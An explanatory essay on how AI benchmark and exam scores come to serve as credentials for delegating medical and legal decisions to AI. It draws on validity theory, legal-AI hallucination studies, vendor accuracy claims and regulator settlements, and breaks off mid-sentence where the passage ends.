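# When benchmark scores become credentials for delegating high-stakes judgment to AI

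## How a test score comes to stand for fitness to decide

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and the scores then appear in sales material, news reports, purchasing decisions and regulation. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers and regulators use capability tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and organisations use them to judge whether it can take over particular tasks. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators that a model poses systemic risk. Developers of models found to pose such a risk have heavier obligations.

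When a test result becomes the reason for trusting a system with a decision, it works as a credential, as a licence does for a person. The linguist Emily Bender used that word in The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024). She would not take a medical question to a language model, but thought people might if someone presented its exam score as its credentials.

### How a benchmark produces a score

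One of the most cited benchmarks of that period was Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), which The Markup examined in detail. It has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from physics to accounting. Students gathered them from free websites, and some came from practice material for the US medical licensing exam. An evaluator puts each question to the model and checks the reply against an answer key. The share of correct replies becomes the single score that companies quote at launches and newspapers repeat. In December 2023 Google's chief executive reported a score of 90.0% for Gemini and called it the first model to outperform human experts on the test.

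"Correct" here means that the reply agrees with a reference standard, the answer that the scorer treats as right. For a multiple-choice question, the standard is the answer key. For a medical case, it may be a panel's diagnosis or just what the treating doctor wrote down. When the standard is the treating doctor's answer, the score measures concordance, the share of cases in which a system and a human give the same or a compatible answer. The 99.2% associated with Utah's AI prescription pilots is a concordance rate. Concordance is not quite accuracy, since the doctor and the software can agree and both be wrong.

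Essays and treatment plans have no answer key, so evaluators write a rubric, a set of scoring levels with explicit criteria for each. They give it to human graders or to an LLM judge, a large language model that grades the output of an AI system. An LLM judge makes it affordable to mark thousands of long answers, but its marks need checking. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to compare them with human marks on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU.

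Even the way an evaluator counts correct answers affects the score. A model that gets a certain kind of question right half the time scores 50% if the evaluator averages its attempts, but about 94% if one success in four independent attempts is enough. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things, and readers can seldom tell from the headline which one they are seeing.

### Four degrees of delegation

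Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision, or shape it so strongly that the human seldom departs from it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes in its definition a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. That is worth keeping in mind, because no benchmark measures accountability. Four degrees cover most of the arrangements that people propose:

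1. The AI advises, and a person decides.
2. The AI decides, and a person reviews every case.
3. The AI decides, and a person reviews a sample of cases.
4. The AI decides alone.

Official schemes use slightly different categories. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group that wants states to license clinical AI, distinguishes informational, advisory, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous systems. Supervised autonomous systems require a licensed human who can intervene, while fully autonomous systems need no human supervision "for each distinct case". A clinic whose doctor reads one case in twenty could plausibly claim either label, which is a good reason to distinguish full review from sampled review.

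The effect of human review also depends on what happens if the human does nothing. The American Medical Association sorts autonomous software on this basis in its guidance for medical billing codes. Its older *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* describes three levels. At the lowest, the software offers options that a physician must act on. At the middle level, it starts the action but alerts the physician, who can override it. At the highest, the physician has to take the initiative to contest the action. The revised *CPT Appendix S* keeps that default at the highest level, so treatment continues unless a clinician steps in. Two hospitals can therefore both truthfully say that a doctor reviews every case, even if only one of them requires the doctor to respond before treatment goes ahead.

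The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI systems prescribe medication without human sign-off. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) take the bill as their starting point in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. Utah has already let software from a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions autonomously under a pilot. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, Bressman (2026) urges wariness about the pilot.

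### The chain of inference inside a credential

"It scored 94%, so let it decide" sounds like one step. It is four:

score → ability → performance in this setting → acceptable outcomes → permission to decide

A system can score well on a test without being fit to decide. In an invented example, a hospital receives a thousand letters a month from family doctors about patients with back pain. Most need physiotherapy, but a few have a compressed bundle of nerves at the base of the spine and need a scan the same day. The hospital is considering an AI system that reads the letters and decides which patients are urgent. The system scored 94% on a benchmark of 500 written back-pain cases.

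The score shows an ability to recognise urgent back pain if the system would do about as well on fresh cases of the same sort. It may not show this if the 500 cases were on the internet when the developer trained the model. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The hospital cares about generalized accuracy, which has a wider margin of error.

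Even if the software has the ability that the benchmark tests, that ability can fail to transfer to the hospital. The benchmark cases mention every relevant symptom because they were written to have an answer. The hospital's letters are shorter, and some family doctors forget to say whether the patient has any numbness. A triage nurse would call the doctor to ask, but the software sorts the letter as it stands.

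Or suppose it does transfer, and the system gets 94% of the real letters right. Whether the outcomes are acceptable depends on which letters it gets wrong. If it sends patients with ordinary back pain for a scan, the hospital wastes some money. If it misses patients with compressed nerves, some of them will not walk again. The score is 94% either way. Outcomes also depend on things outside the software, such as whether a scanner is free that afternoon.

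Finally, even if the outcomes are good, the hospital might still lack grounds to hand the decision over, for reasons that more testing will not resolve. The law may require a clinician to make the decision, patients may have no way to ask for a second look, and nobody may have agreed to take responsibility for patients the system misses.

A low score can also mislead, because a break early in the chain does not mean the later links fail. A system might score 60% because it writes paragraphs where the marking program expects a single letter, and still sort real referrals very well.

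Real benchmark scores are also used to support claims that go beyond what the test measured. Reuel cites the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, when Anthropic presented a score of 87% on a benchmark called GPQA as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One reader might conclude from the score that the model can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework. The score is far better evidence for the second conclusion. Reuel doubts that it supports even Anthropic's own description, since choosing among options need not involve reasoning.

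### Why an exam pass means something different for a model

Scores on professional exams are taken for credentials more readily than other scores, because those exams are credentials for people. But what an exam certifies depends on everything else the candidate has had to do.

*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reports that most US jurisdictions require at least seven years of post-secondary education, including three at an accredited law school, before a candidate may sit the bar exam. About one candidate in five still fails at the first attempt. The exam can be a small sample of legal skill because it comes after this training. Human candidates who can answer the questions have mostly also learned much that the exam leaves out, since the same training taught them both. The examiner relies on that correlation without having to test it.

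There is no reason to assume that a model's test score correlates with the other abilities it would suggest in a person. The model may have learned to answer the questions without learning the rest. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) makes this point about board exams at the end of medical school. Sitting one implies that a person has a certain level of training, but a model's correct answers do not generally imply the same abilities.

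The early GPT results, now historical, are the standard example. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the questions correctly on a full practice version of the bar exam's multiple-choice section, where guessing would give 25%. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* predicted that a model would pass that section in the near future, and GPT-4 did so within months. GPT-4 scored 297 on the whole exam, which the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* compared with the 273 that Arizona requires, a high threshold by US standards. GPT-4 also reached passing scores on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) without special medical training.

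OpenAI said that GPT-4's bar exam score put it around the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that this ranking depended heavily on the comparison group. The score is roughly at the 90th percentile among people who took the exam in Illinois in February, when most test takers have already failed once. The same score is near the 68th percentile among July test takers and near the 62nd among first-time test takers. Compared only with people who passed, GPT-4 scored slightly below the median overall and around the 15th percentile on the essays.

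Even a better percentile would be weak evidence that a model can do a lawyer's work. Martínez notes that a model trained on a vast corpus is in effect taking a closed-book exam with the book open, and that practising lawyers do not spend their days answering multiple-choice questions about general law that is not specific to any state.

In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) make a decent case that licensing exams are meaningful evidence of expertise because professionals administer them and grade them against a fixed pass mark. They tested an open 31-billion-parameter model on fourteen past exams on nuclear engineering fundamentals, each with the 80% pass mark that human reactor operators face. The unmodified model answered 52% of the questions correctly and passed none of the exams. The best version,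 with extra training and a handbook to search, answered 79.8% correctly and passed eight.

That is far more informative than a developer's general description, but Hwang and colleagues confine their claim to generic knowledge. The exam papers don't cover emergency operating procedures or the rules of a particular plant, and a human candidate must also pass a site-specific written exam and an operating test to get a licence.

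Medicine has the same structure, and some doctors and lawyers want to apply all of it to AI, not just the exam. The table condenses a comparison published by Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, and based on work by Bressman and colleagues.

| Safeguard | Human clinician | Proposal for clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Accredited degree, board exams, supervised training | Tests of set competencies, then a supervised pilot in accredited centres |
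| Scope | Approved services, patient groups and autonomy | Approved functions, patient groups and autonomy |
| Local permission | The hospital grants privileges and can suspend them | The hospital's AI committee grants privileges and can switch the model off |
| Upkeep | Continuing education and periodic tests | Yearly reruns of updated benchmarks, plus reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | State boards can fine, suspend or revoke | Boards can require fixes, suspend or revoke; developers become liable as autonomy rises |

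A model that arrives with an exam score and nothing else has completed half of the top row.

A 2026 proposal by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel also gives the exam a limited role. As Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, an AI system would first have to match the median score of recent human candidates on all three USMLE steps. It would then see a set number of patients in a clinic while human clinicians reviewed the cases. It would get a licence only after that, for a defined scope in that one setting, and the licence would expire after a year or two unless the regulator renewed it.

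### Why people lean on scores anyway

It is still reasonable to look at scores. A hospital manager or a judge who has to form a view of an AI system usually has little else to go on, and the alternatives are worse, such as a colleague's anecdote or a polished demonstration with examples the vendor chose. On a benchmark, every system at least gets the same questions. Benchmarks were originally meant for this kind of comparison. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) trace them back to computer hardware, where buyers, particularly governments, needed a fair way to compare vendors.

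Benchmark scores are also easy to obtain. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* recommends automated benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but warns that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. This convenience influences which tests people run. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at Berkeley, says that medical exams are the most available medical tests and are easy to download and run. The same article cites a review in which only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data. Raji thinks that much of the optimism about medical AI began with exam scores and is now leading to deployments on real patients.

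People can also treat an exam as evidence only when the result is good. In the summer of 2025, the company OpenEvidence announced a score of 100% on the USMLE, and people shared the result widely as proof of the product's ability. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski asks whether people would have treated a bad score as a weakness to fix or dismissed the exam as unlike real medicine. Anyone who would have dismissed a bad score for that reason has little reason to be reassured by a good one.

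People who work with benchmarks daily seem warier of them. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 researchers, engineers and policy staff in the United States in September 2024. Nearly all found scores useful for comparing models. In product and policy work, few thought scores showed whether a model was good enough to use, and low scores were more likely to rule a model out than high scores were to get it accepted. One developer had never seen anyone make a launch decision based on a benchmark, and another interviewee got nervous when people proposed doing so. The sample is small, and most of these people could build their own tests when the public ones fell short. A clinic or a court usually can't, so it has to rely more on published scores.

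## Stating the claim and tracing the number to its test

A clinic or court that can't run its own tests can still find out what a published score measures. It helps to write down two things before looking at the score. The first is the decision it wants to hand over, including which cases the decision covers, what happens next, who reviews it, and what a mistake does to the person concerned. The second is the claim that would have to be true for handing over that decision to be sensible.

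The hospital with the back-pain letters might decide that the software will sort every letter and a nurse will read only the ones it marks urgent. The hospital then needs to claim that hardly any of the patients marked routine, whose letters nobody reads, have compressed nerves. A vendor's "94% accurate at triage" is a different claim, because it combines missed emergencies and needless scans in one figure. Anyone who sees the 94% first is likely to write a claim that it happens to support.

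### Matching the claim to the test

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reduces the comparison to three questions: what exactly someone is claiming about the system, what they tested, and whether the two match.

A claim about a model can concern a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something an evaluator can measure directly, such as how often the model gets sums right. A construct is something abstract that an evaluator can only infer, such as intelligence. High marks on standardised maths tests are good evidence that a model will do as a calculator. Mathematical Olympiad problems are far harder, but a harder test does not by itself support a broader claim, so high marks on them are much weaker evidence that the model is intelligent.

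To check the match, they borrow five kinds of validity from educational testing:

- **Content:** does the test cover all the relevant cases?
- **Criterion:** do its results agree with an accepted standard?
- **Construct:** does it measure the ability it is supposed to measure?
- **External:** do the results hold in other settings?
- **Consequential:** what happens to people when others act on the scores?

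The worked example is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), the science question set behind Anthropic's "graduate-level reasoning" claim. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of the questions correctly. A model that scores 87% has beaten them, which helps explain why companies quote the score.

The narrowest claim one could make from a GPQA score is that the model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Salaudeen and colleagues think GPQA mostly supports this claim, since experts curated the questions and the results carry over to other graduate-level assessments. The broader claim that the model can answer specialised questions across the sciences needs evidence from elsewhere, because GPQA has no questions on engineering or medicine and no open-ended questions.

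They find the broadest claim, that the model has a general ability to reason, largely unsupported. To support it, a developer would have to show, among other things, that GPQA covers diverse kinds of reasoning, that its scores correlate with scores on other reasoning tests, and that the ability extends to tasks outside science, such as logic puzzles.

Salaudeen and colleagues describe these ratings as subjective, and a reader could rate the middle claim more generously, because a model that knows graduate physics and chemistry probably knows a fair amount of engineering. But a buyer who needs engineering answers can ask for an engineering test instead of relying on that inference.

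They want regulators to make developers state which claims a system's evaluations support, and why, before the system goes into use in a field such as health care. A buyer can ask for the same thing in a contract without waiting for a regulator.

### Six choices behind a score

Once the claim is written down, the buyer needs to find the test behind it. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, PNAS, July 2026) lists six choices that anyone running a benchmark has to make: the task, the data, the protocol, the measurements, the systems and how much to publish. Each can change the score even if the software stays the same. The paper is about legal AI, where buyers have little independent information and the errors are public. In Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), Daniel Ho, a co-author of the paper, puts the number of legal cases involving hallucinated facts,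 cases or laws at over 1,700.

A score is evidence only about the task that was tested. An AI legal assistant may summarise opinions, draft contracts and check whether a precedent still stands. If the vendor tests only the summaries, the score is not evidence of how well it drafts contracts. Buyers can easily miss this when one product does all three.

The data matter because two tests of the same task can contain very different questions. The best-documented example concerns legal research tools from 2024. These tools search a legal database, and a language model writes an answer from the documents they find. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations this way. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

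In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) checked these promises with 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned law that varies by place or has changed over time, such as overruled cases. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers publicly registered the questions before the test so they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. They pasted each question into the products and graded the replies by hand. A separate grader regraded 48 of the replies using only the written criteria and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them.

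"Hallucination-Free?" counts a reply as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or cites a source that does not support it, so the term covers more than invented cases. When asked for notable opinions by a judge who never existed, LexisNexis's tool cited a real case that a different judge had decided. That reply counts as a hallucination, although the citation is "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that its link works.

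By this definition, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and answered 65% accurately. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on 33% and answered 42% accurately. One of its replies included the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a question of federal law. All the tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database.

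A narrower Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated on just over one question in six, about as often as Lexis+ AI. But it gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, either declining or citing nothing. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinations. It therefore looks much less reliable than Lexis+ AI when hallucinations are measured as a share of complete answers rather than of all questions.

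Thomson Reuters replied that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in its own tests. Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, said the company tested it on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. He suggested that the Stanford researchers had included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask. He also pointed out that the product had warned users about inaccuracies since its launch.

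An error rate of 10% and a hallucination rate of 33% could both be right. Magesh and colleagues deliberately asked hard questions and did not offer their figure as an estimate for all legal queries. They were testing whether retrieval had solved hallucination, as the advertising suggested, and hard questions are a fair test of that. Lawyers who mostly ask easier questions may well see a rate closer to 10%.

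The two sides may also have meant different things by accuracy. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) set the company's 90% against the study's 42%, an even wider gap. In the study, a quarter of the tool's answers were incomplete but not false, and Thomson Reuters may have counted some of those as accurate. The company's response included neither its test questions nor a definition of accuracy. Guha and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Stanford study, conclude that nobody can explain the discrepancy without knowing how the company built its test. A law firm also can't tell which figure applies to its own work.

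The protocol is how an evaluator runs the test, including the wording of the prompts and the number of attempts allowed. Google used a non-standard prompting technique to get Gemini's score of 90.0% on MMLU, which let the company claim that Gemini outperformed GPT-4. When researchers ran both models under the same conditions, GPT-4 did better. Such a technique is fine if customers will use it too, but then the evaluator should also use it on the competing model.

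A score can hide poor results on the cases that matter most, depending on what is measured. Guha and colleagues cite a system for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its ROC AUC, the chance that it rates a random X-ray with a collapsed lung above a random one without, was 0.87 overall but 0.77 for patients without a chest drain. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so doctors already know about most of the patients who have a drain, and the system would have been useful for those who don't.

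A developer can also choose which systems to enter. On Chatbot Arena, users give two models the same prompt and vote for the better reply, and companies advertise their place in the resulting ranking. Guha and colleagues describe an analysis that uncovered undisclosed policies favouring a few providers, which could test many variants in private and publish only the best score.

Entering several variants of a model and reporting only the best score raises that score even when the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be, on average, about 15 points above the variants' true level. Meta also entered a different version of its model from the one it released, so the rank did not apply to the model people could use.

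LexisNexis similarly used the Stanford study to advertise that its tool gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of a Thomson Reuters product. That is correct for Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters's own practice articles, but the ratio is about one and a half for AI-Assisted Research, the closer competitor. Thomson Reuters is partly to blame for any confusion, because it turned down three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research before the first results came out.

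Whoever runs the test has to decide how much to publish. Publishing the questions lets outsiders check them, but developers can then train on them, deliberately or not. Private questions make a test harder to game but also harder to check, which is less of a worry when an independent body holds them than when the seller does. NIST, for example, has run its own evaluations of face recognition systems on private data since 1994, and its results let buyers compare performance on particular groups of people.

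Law has no equivalent of the NIST programme. Vendors have the money and skill to run good tests, but they also have a product to sell. Law firms know what real work looks like, but they compete with each other and have reason to keep their results private. Academics often lack access to the products, and bar associations lack technical staff. So the vendor's figure is often the only one available.

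### Paxton AI's two scores of 94%

Paxton AI sells legal research software. In July 2024, it announced "94%+ accuracy" on the Stanford Legal Hallucination Benchmark. The number is easy to trace because Paxton AI published its method and detailed results, which few vendors do.

The actual average was 93.82%, so the plus sign is wrong. The denominator matters more. The software answered 83.3% of the questions correctly, hallucinated on 5.3% and declined to answer 11.4%. Paxton AI calculated accuracy after leaving out the questions that the software declined:

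correct ÷ (correct + hallucinated) = 83.3 ÷ 88.6 ≈ 94%

This is defensible because most lawyers would prefer no answer to a false one, and some of the questions were about dissents that did not exist, which it was correct to decline. But a firm that wants to know how often it will get a usable answer needs a figure closer to 83%.

The test was also narrower than the headline suggests. Paxton AI sampled 1,600 questions of eight types, such as whether a case exists, which court decided it and who wrote the majority opinion. It left out three other types for technical reasons, and the six most complex tasks in the original research were not in the public data. The result is decent evidence that the software can look up facts about cases. Paxton AI made the much broader suggestion that high scores on such tasks signal "a trustworthy aid in complex legal analyses".

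By then, Paxton AI had another 94% score, for its citator, a tool that tells lawyers whether later courts have overruled or criticised a case. The company tested it on 2,400 examples, in which it had to decide whether a case had been overturned or upheld. This appears to be the dataset that Guha and colleagues criticise as too easy. They say "bag-of-words" models, which only look at which words occur in a text, get nearly everything right on it, so a score of 94% would be unremarkable.

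Real citator work is harder. Guha and colleagues mention an earlier study that found that established products disagreed frequently and made "egregious errors." *Citator Expert Annotation Project* (Gao, 2025) describes a harder test that the Free Law Project was building, for which 30 legal experts read case law and marked negative treatment by hand.

Guha and colleagues quote the headline about the hallucination benchmark, but their description fits the citator test. Even specialists writing about misleading scores seem to have attached their criticism to the wrong 94% result. The two are easy to confuse because both tests have Stanford in the name and both results round to the same number. Artificial Lawyer's *Paxton Hits 94% Accuracy On Stanford GenAI Benchmark* (2024) distinguishes between the two tests.

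Paxton AI later used the hallucination score as a credential. In a 2025 press release, the company reported that the judges of a legal technology award had singled out the score. Its sales page, *The Leading AI Solution for Attorneys*, shows the 94% in a row of statistics beside the number of lawyers who use the product. Few people who see it there will think to ask about the questions the software declined.

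### Two cases in which regulators checked

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's September 2024 announcement of a settlement with Pieces. The attorney general's investigation found that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. In the settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy properly and to make sure hospital staff understood how much to rely on them.

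Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, Healthcare Dive reported. In a statement that Alder published in The HIPAA Journal, the company said the agreement concerned only how it reported hallucination rates under a severity classification, and that the industry had no common classification for this kind of software. The attorney general's announcement gives no corrected rate, so an outsider can't say how far off the advertised one was.

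But the company's defence is a good reason to distrust the number. If "severe" has no common definition, a hospital can't interpret the rate until it has read the vendor's definition. It also needs to know what the vendor counted, since a rate per sentence is very different from a rate per patient.

To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 outputs contain a severe error, someone has to check about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs and find none. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of reading. A company could have software do the checking, but then the hospital should ask how many errors the software misses.

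Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed that it was over 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) that the developers of the underlying model had trained or fine-tuned it to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing text. On AI-generated text that was not academic, the model was right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

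Workado settled, and the commissioners approved the final order 3-0. The FTC now prohibits the company from advertising the accuracy of its detection products unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. Workado must keep that evidence and post a description of it online within a day of making a claim.

### What to obtain in writing

A buyer has the most leverage before signing. Vendors sometimes have good reasons to keep their test questions private, but they can still show a sample or let an outsider run the test. Before using a score to justify a decision, a buyer should have:

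- the claim in one sentence, including the decision that the vendor thinks the score supports;
- the name, version and date of the test, and who ran it and paid for it;
- a sample of the questions, an account of where they came from, and a list of anything the tester left out;
- the exact version and settings of the system in the test, and any differences from the product on sale;
- the definition of a correct answer and of each kind of error, and who or what did the grading;
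- the number of correct, wrong, incomplete and declined answers, for each type of case;
- the results for every version that the vendor tested, including the ones it did not publish.

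## Does the test measure the ability the decision needs?

A vendor can supply everything on that list and still have tested the wrong thing. The hospital may learn that the 94% came from 500 written back-pain cases, that doctors graded the answers and that the vendor left nothing out. It still has to ask about construct validity, which here means whether getting those cases right takes the same ability as spotting a compressed nerve in a family doctor's letter.

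### Validating an inference, not a test

Psychologists faced this problem long before software developers did, because they have to infer traits such as openness to experience from people's answers. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the standard starting point, argues that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of relations to other constructs and to observable things. Scores on a new arithmetic test, for example, should correlate with scores on other arithmetic tests (convergent validity) and less with scores on vocabulary tests (discriminant validity). If they correlate equally with both, there is no evidence that the new test measures arithmetic in particular.

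Cronbach and Meehl also thought it naive to ask whether a test is valid. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes their reason: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The 500 written cases might be good evidence that the software can identify the warning signs of a compressed nerve, but poor evidence that nobody needs to read the routine letters.

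Samuel Messick and Michael Kane built on this. Messick treated the other kinds of validity, and the consequences of using a test, as parts of construct validity. Kane described validation as an argument. Whoever wants to use a score states how they intend to interpret and use it, sets out the assumptions behind that interpretation and use, and looks for evidence for and against each one.

Some theorists disagree. Denny Borsboom and colleagues treat validity as a property of the test itself, which is valid if the trait it is meant to measure causes the scores. Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen object to putting all of validity under construct validity because they think this undervalues usefulness. If one exam reliably predicts results on another, people can use it for that purpose even if nobody agrees on what it measures.

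Kane's version suits delegation best, since the hospital has to defend a particular use. But Lissitz and Samuelsen's point would save the hospital a lot of work. The hospital doesn't need a theory of clinical reasoning if it knows that systems scoring above 90% on the written cases miss almost no emergencies in real letters. Vendors rarely offer such data, so buyers argue about abilities instead.

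The hospital could collect four kinds of evidence, and each would tell it something different.

Content evidence is about what the test covers. A spinal surgeon could check whether the 500 cases include the different symptoms of a compressed nerve, such as numbness, bladder trouble or weakness in both legs. If only six of the 500 patients have a compressed nerve, the score gives almost no evidence about how often the AI misses these emergencies.

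Criterion evidence compares the score with an outside standard. The hospital could run the software on last year's letters and check its answers against what the scans eventually found.

Construct evidence matters when someone claims the software has an ability, such as reasoning about spinal emergencies. If it can do this, its answers should stay the same when someone rewords a letter, and change when someone deletes the sentence about numbness, the only sign of urgency. Software that still answers "urgent" without that sentence must be relying on something else, perhaps the length of the letter.

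Consequential evidence shows what happens once people act on the scores. Family doctors might learn that the word "numbness" gets their patients a scan and start putting it in every letter. The vendor's figure could have been right on the day of the test but wrong a year later because the hospital relied on it.

Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to AI by asking how far a claim goes beyond what was measured. If the claim is about the same thing, such as accuracy on more questions of the same kind, the evaluator mainly needs to show that the questions cover the subject and that the result holds in other settings. If the claim is about a different measurable thing, the evaluator also needs evidence that the test result predicts it. A claim about an ability needs the most evidence.

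Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of inferring from a model's score on GPQA, a science quiz, that it can make medical diagnoses. This long inference requires that a high score show scientific reasoning, that scientific reasoning carry over to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning produce correct diagnoses. Psychologists have at least a rough map of how such abilities relate in people, but Salaudeen and colleagues point out that nobody has an explicit one for AI models.

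They would also demand more evidence where mistakes do more harm. A claim about reasoning in medical triage needs strict conditions and independent replication, while a claim about a puzzle game needs much less. The same score can therefore be enough evidence for one buyer but not for another.

### Conditions for each inference

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, turn Kane's approach into a list of conditions. They write the general form as

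M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models, A is the set of assumptions and I is the inference. The score never supports the inference alone. The table gives four of their five kinds of validity, applied to the hospital.

| Inference | Conditions | For the back-pain letters |
|---|---|---|
| The system would do as well on fresh cases of the same sort (internal validity) | The developer did not use the cases to build the system; the cases are independent samples from one population; there are enough of them | The 500 cases were never in the training data |
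| It would do as well on other tests of the task (external validity) | Performance holds with other data and other scoring rules | The score holds on cases that another hospital wrote |
| It is good at the task itself (content validity) | The questions, data and scoring represent the task | The cases include vague and incomplete letters |
| It is useful in this application (consequential validity) | The scoring reflects the real costs of mistakes; the test resembles the application | A missed nerve costs far more marks than a needless scan |

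A score can be sound in other respects and still fail the last set of conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka show this with WeatherBench, which compares weather forecasting models on decades of global data. GraphCast, a machine-learning model, beat a leading physical model on several of the benchmark's measures. Freiesleben and Zezulka think highly of WeatherBench's data and choice of tasks, but don't accept that the scores alone justify using GraphCast in, say, energy planning.

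GraphCast tends to produce blurry forecasts at longer range, because a smooth forecast reduces the risk of large errors. The standard scoring measures often penalise a missed storm too lightly. Energy planners also need to know how uncertain a forecast is, and GraphCast gives no estimate of this.

Some of this is easy to fix. WeatherBench, for example, lets users write their own scoring rules, so an energy company could penalise overestimates of sunshine more heavily than underestimates, since relying on solar power that never arrives can cause a blackout. The hospital could likewise ask for the vendor's raw results and rescore them with its own weights.

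### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Few benchmark designers do all of this. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model cut those to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. They recorded what ability each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored replies and what its designers claimed.

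About 78% of the papers defined the ability, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. If a vendor reports a score for "safety" or "reasoning", researchers probably disagree about what the word covers.

Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. About 43% reused data from other benchmarks, 38% used human exams or other existing sources, and some did both. Reuse saves money but brings in features that made sense only for the original purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles large numbers, which are hard for language models.

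Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On the other benchmarks, a reader can't tell whether one model's two-point lead over another is due to luck. Just over half of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to designers:

1. Define the ability, and say what the definition leaves out.
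2. Measure only that ability, for instance by checking separately whether models can follow the required answer format.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task, rather than whichever are easiest to get.
4. Disclose any reuse of older data, and compare results with those on the original.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by holding some questions back.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
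7. Analyse the errors.
8. Justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability.

A buyer can ask the vendor about any of these. The seventh is probably the most useful to the hospital. If the software fails mainly on letters full of odd abbreviations, it has trouble reading them, which a standard form might solve, but if it fails on clear letters that mention numbness, the problem is its medical judgment.

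The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately, at about 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which supply some of the scores in launch announcements.

### Separating ability from model size

Psychologists test construct validity with statistics as well as argument, and a co-author of the review tried to do the same for language models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, starts from the usual psychological model:

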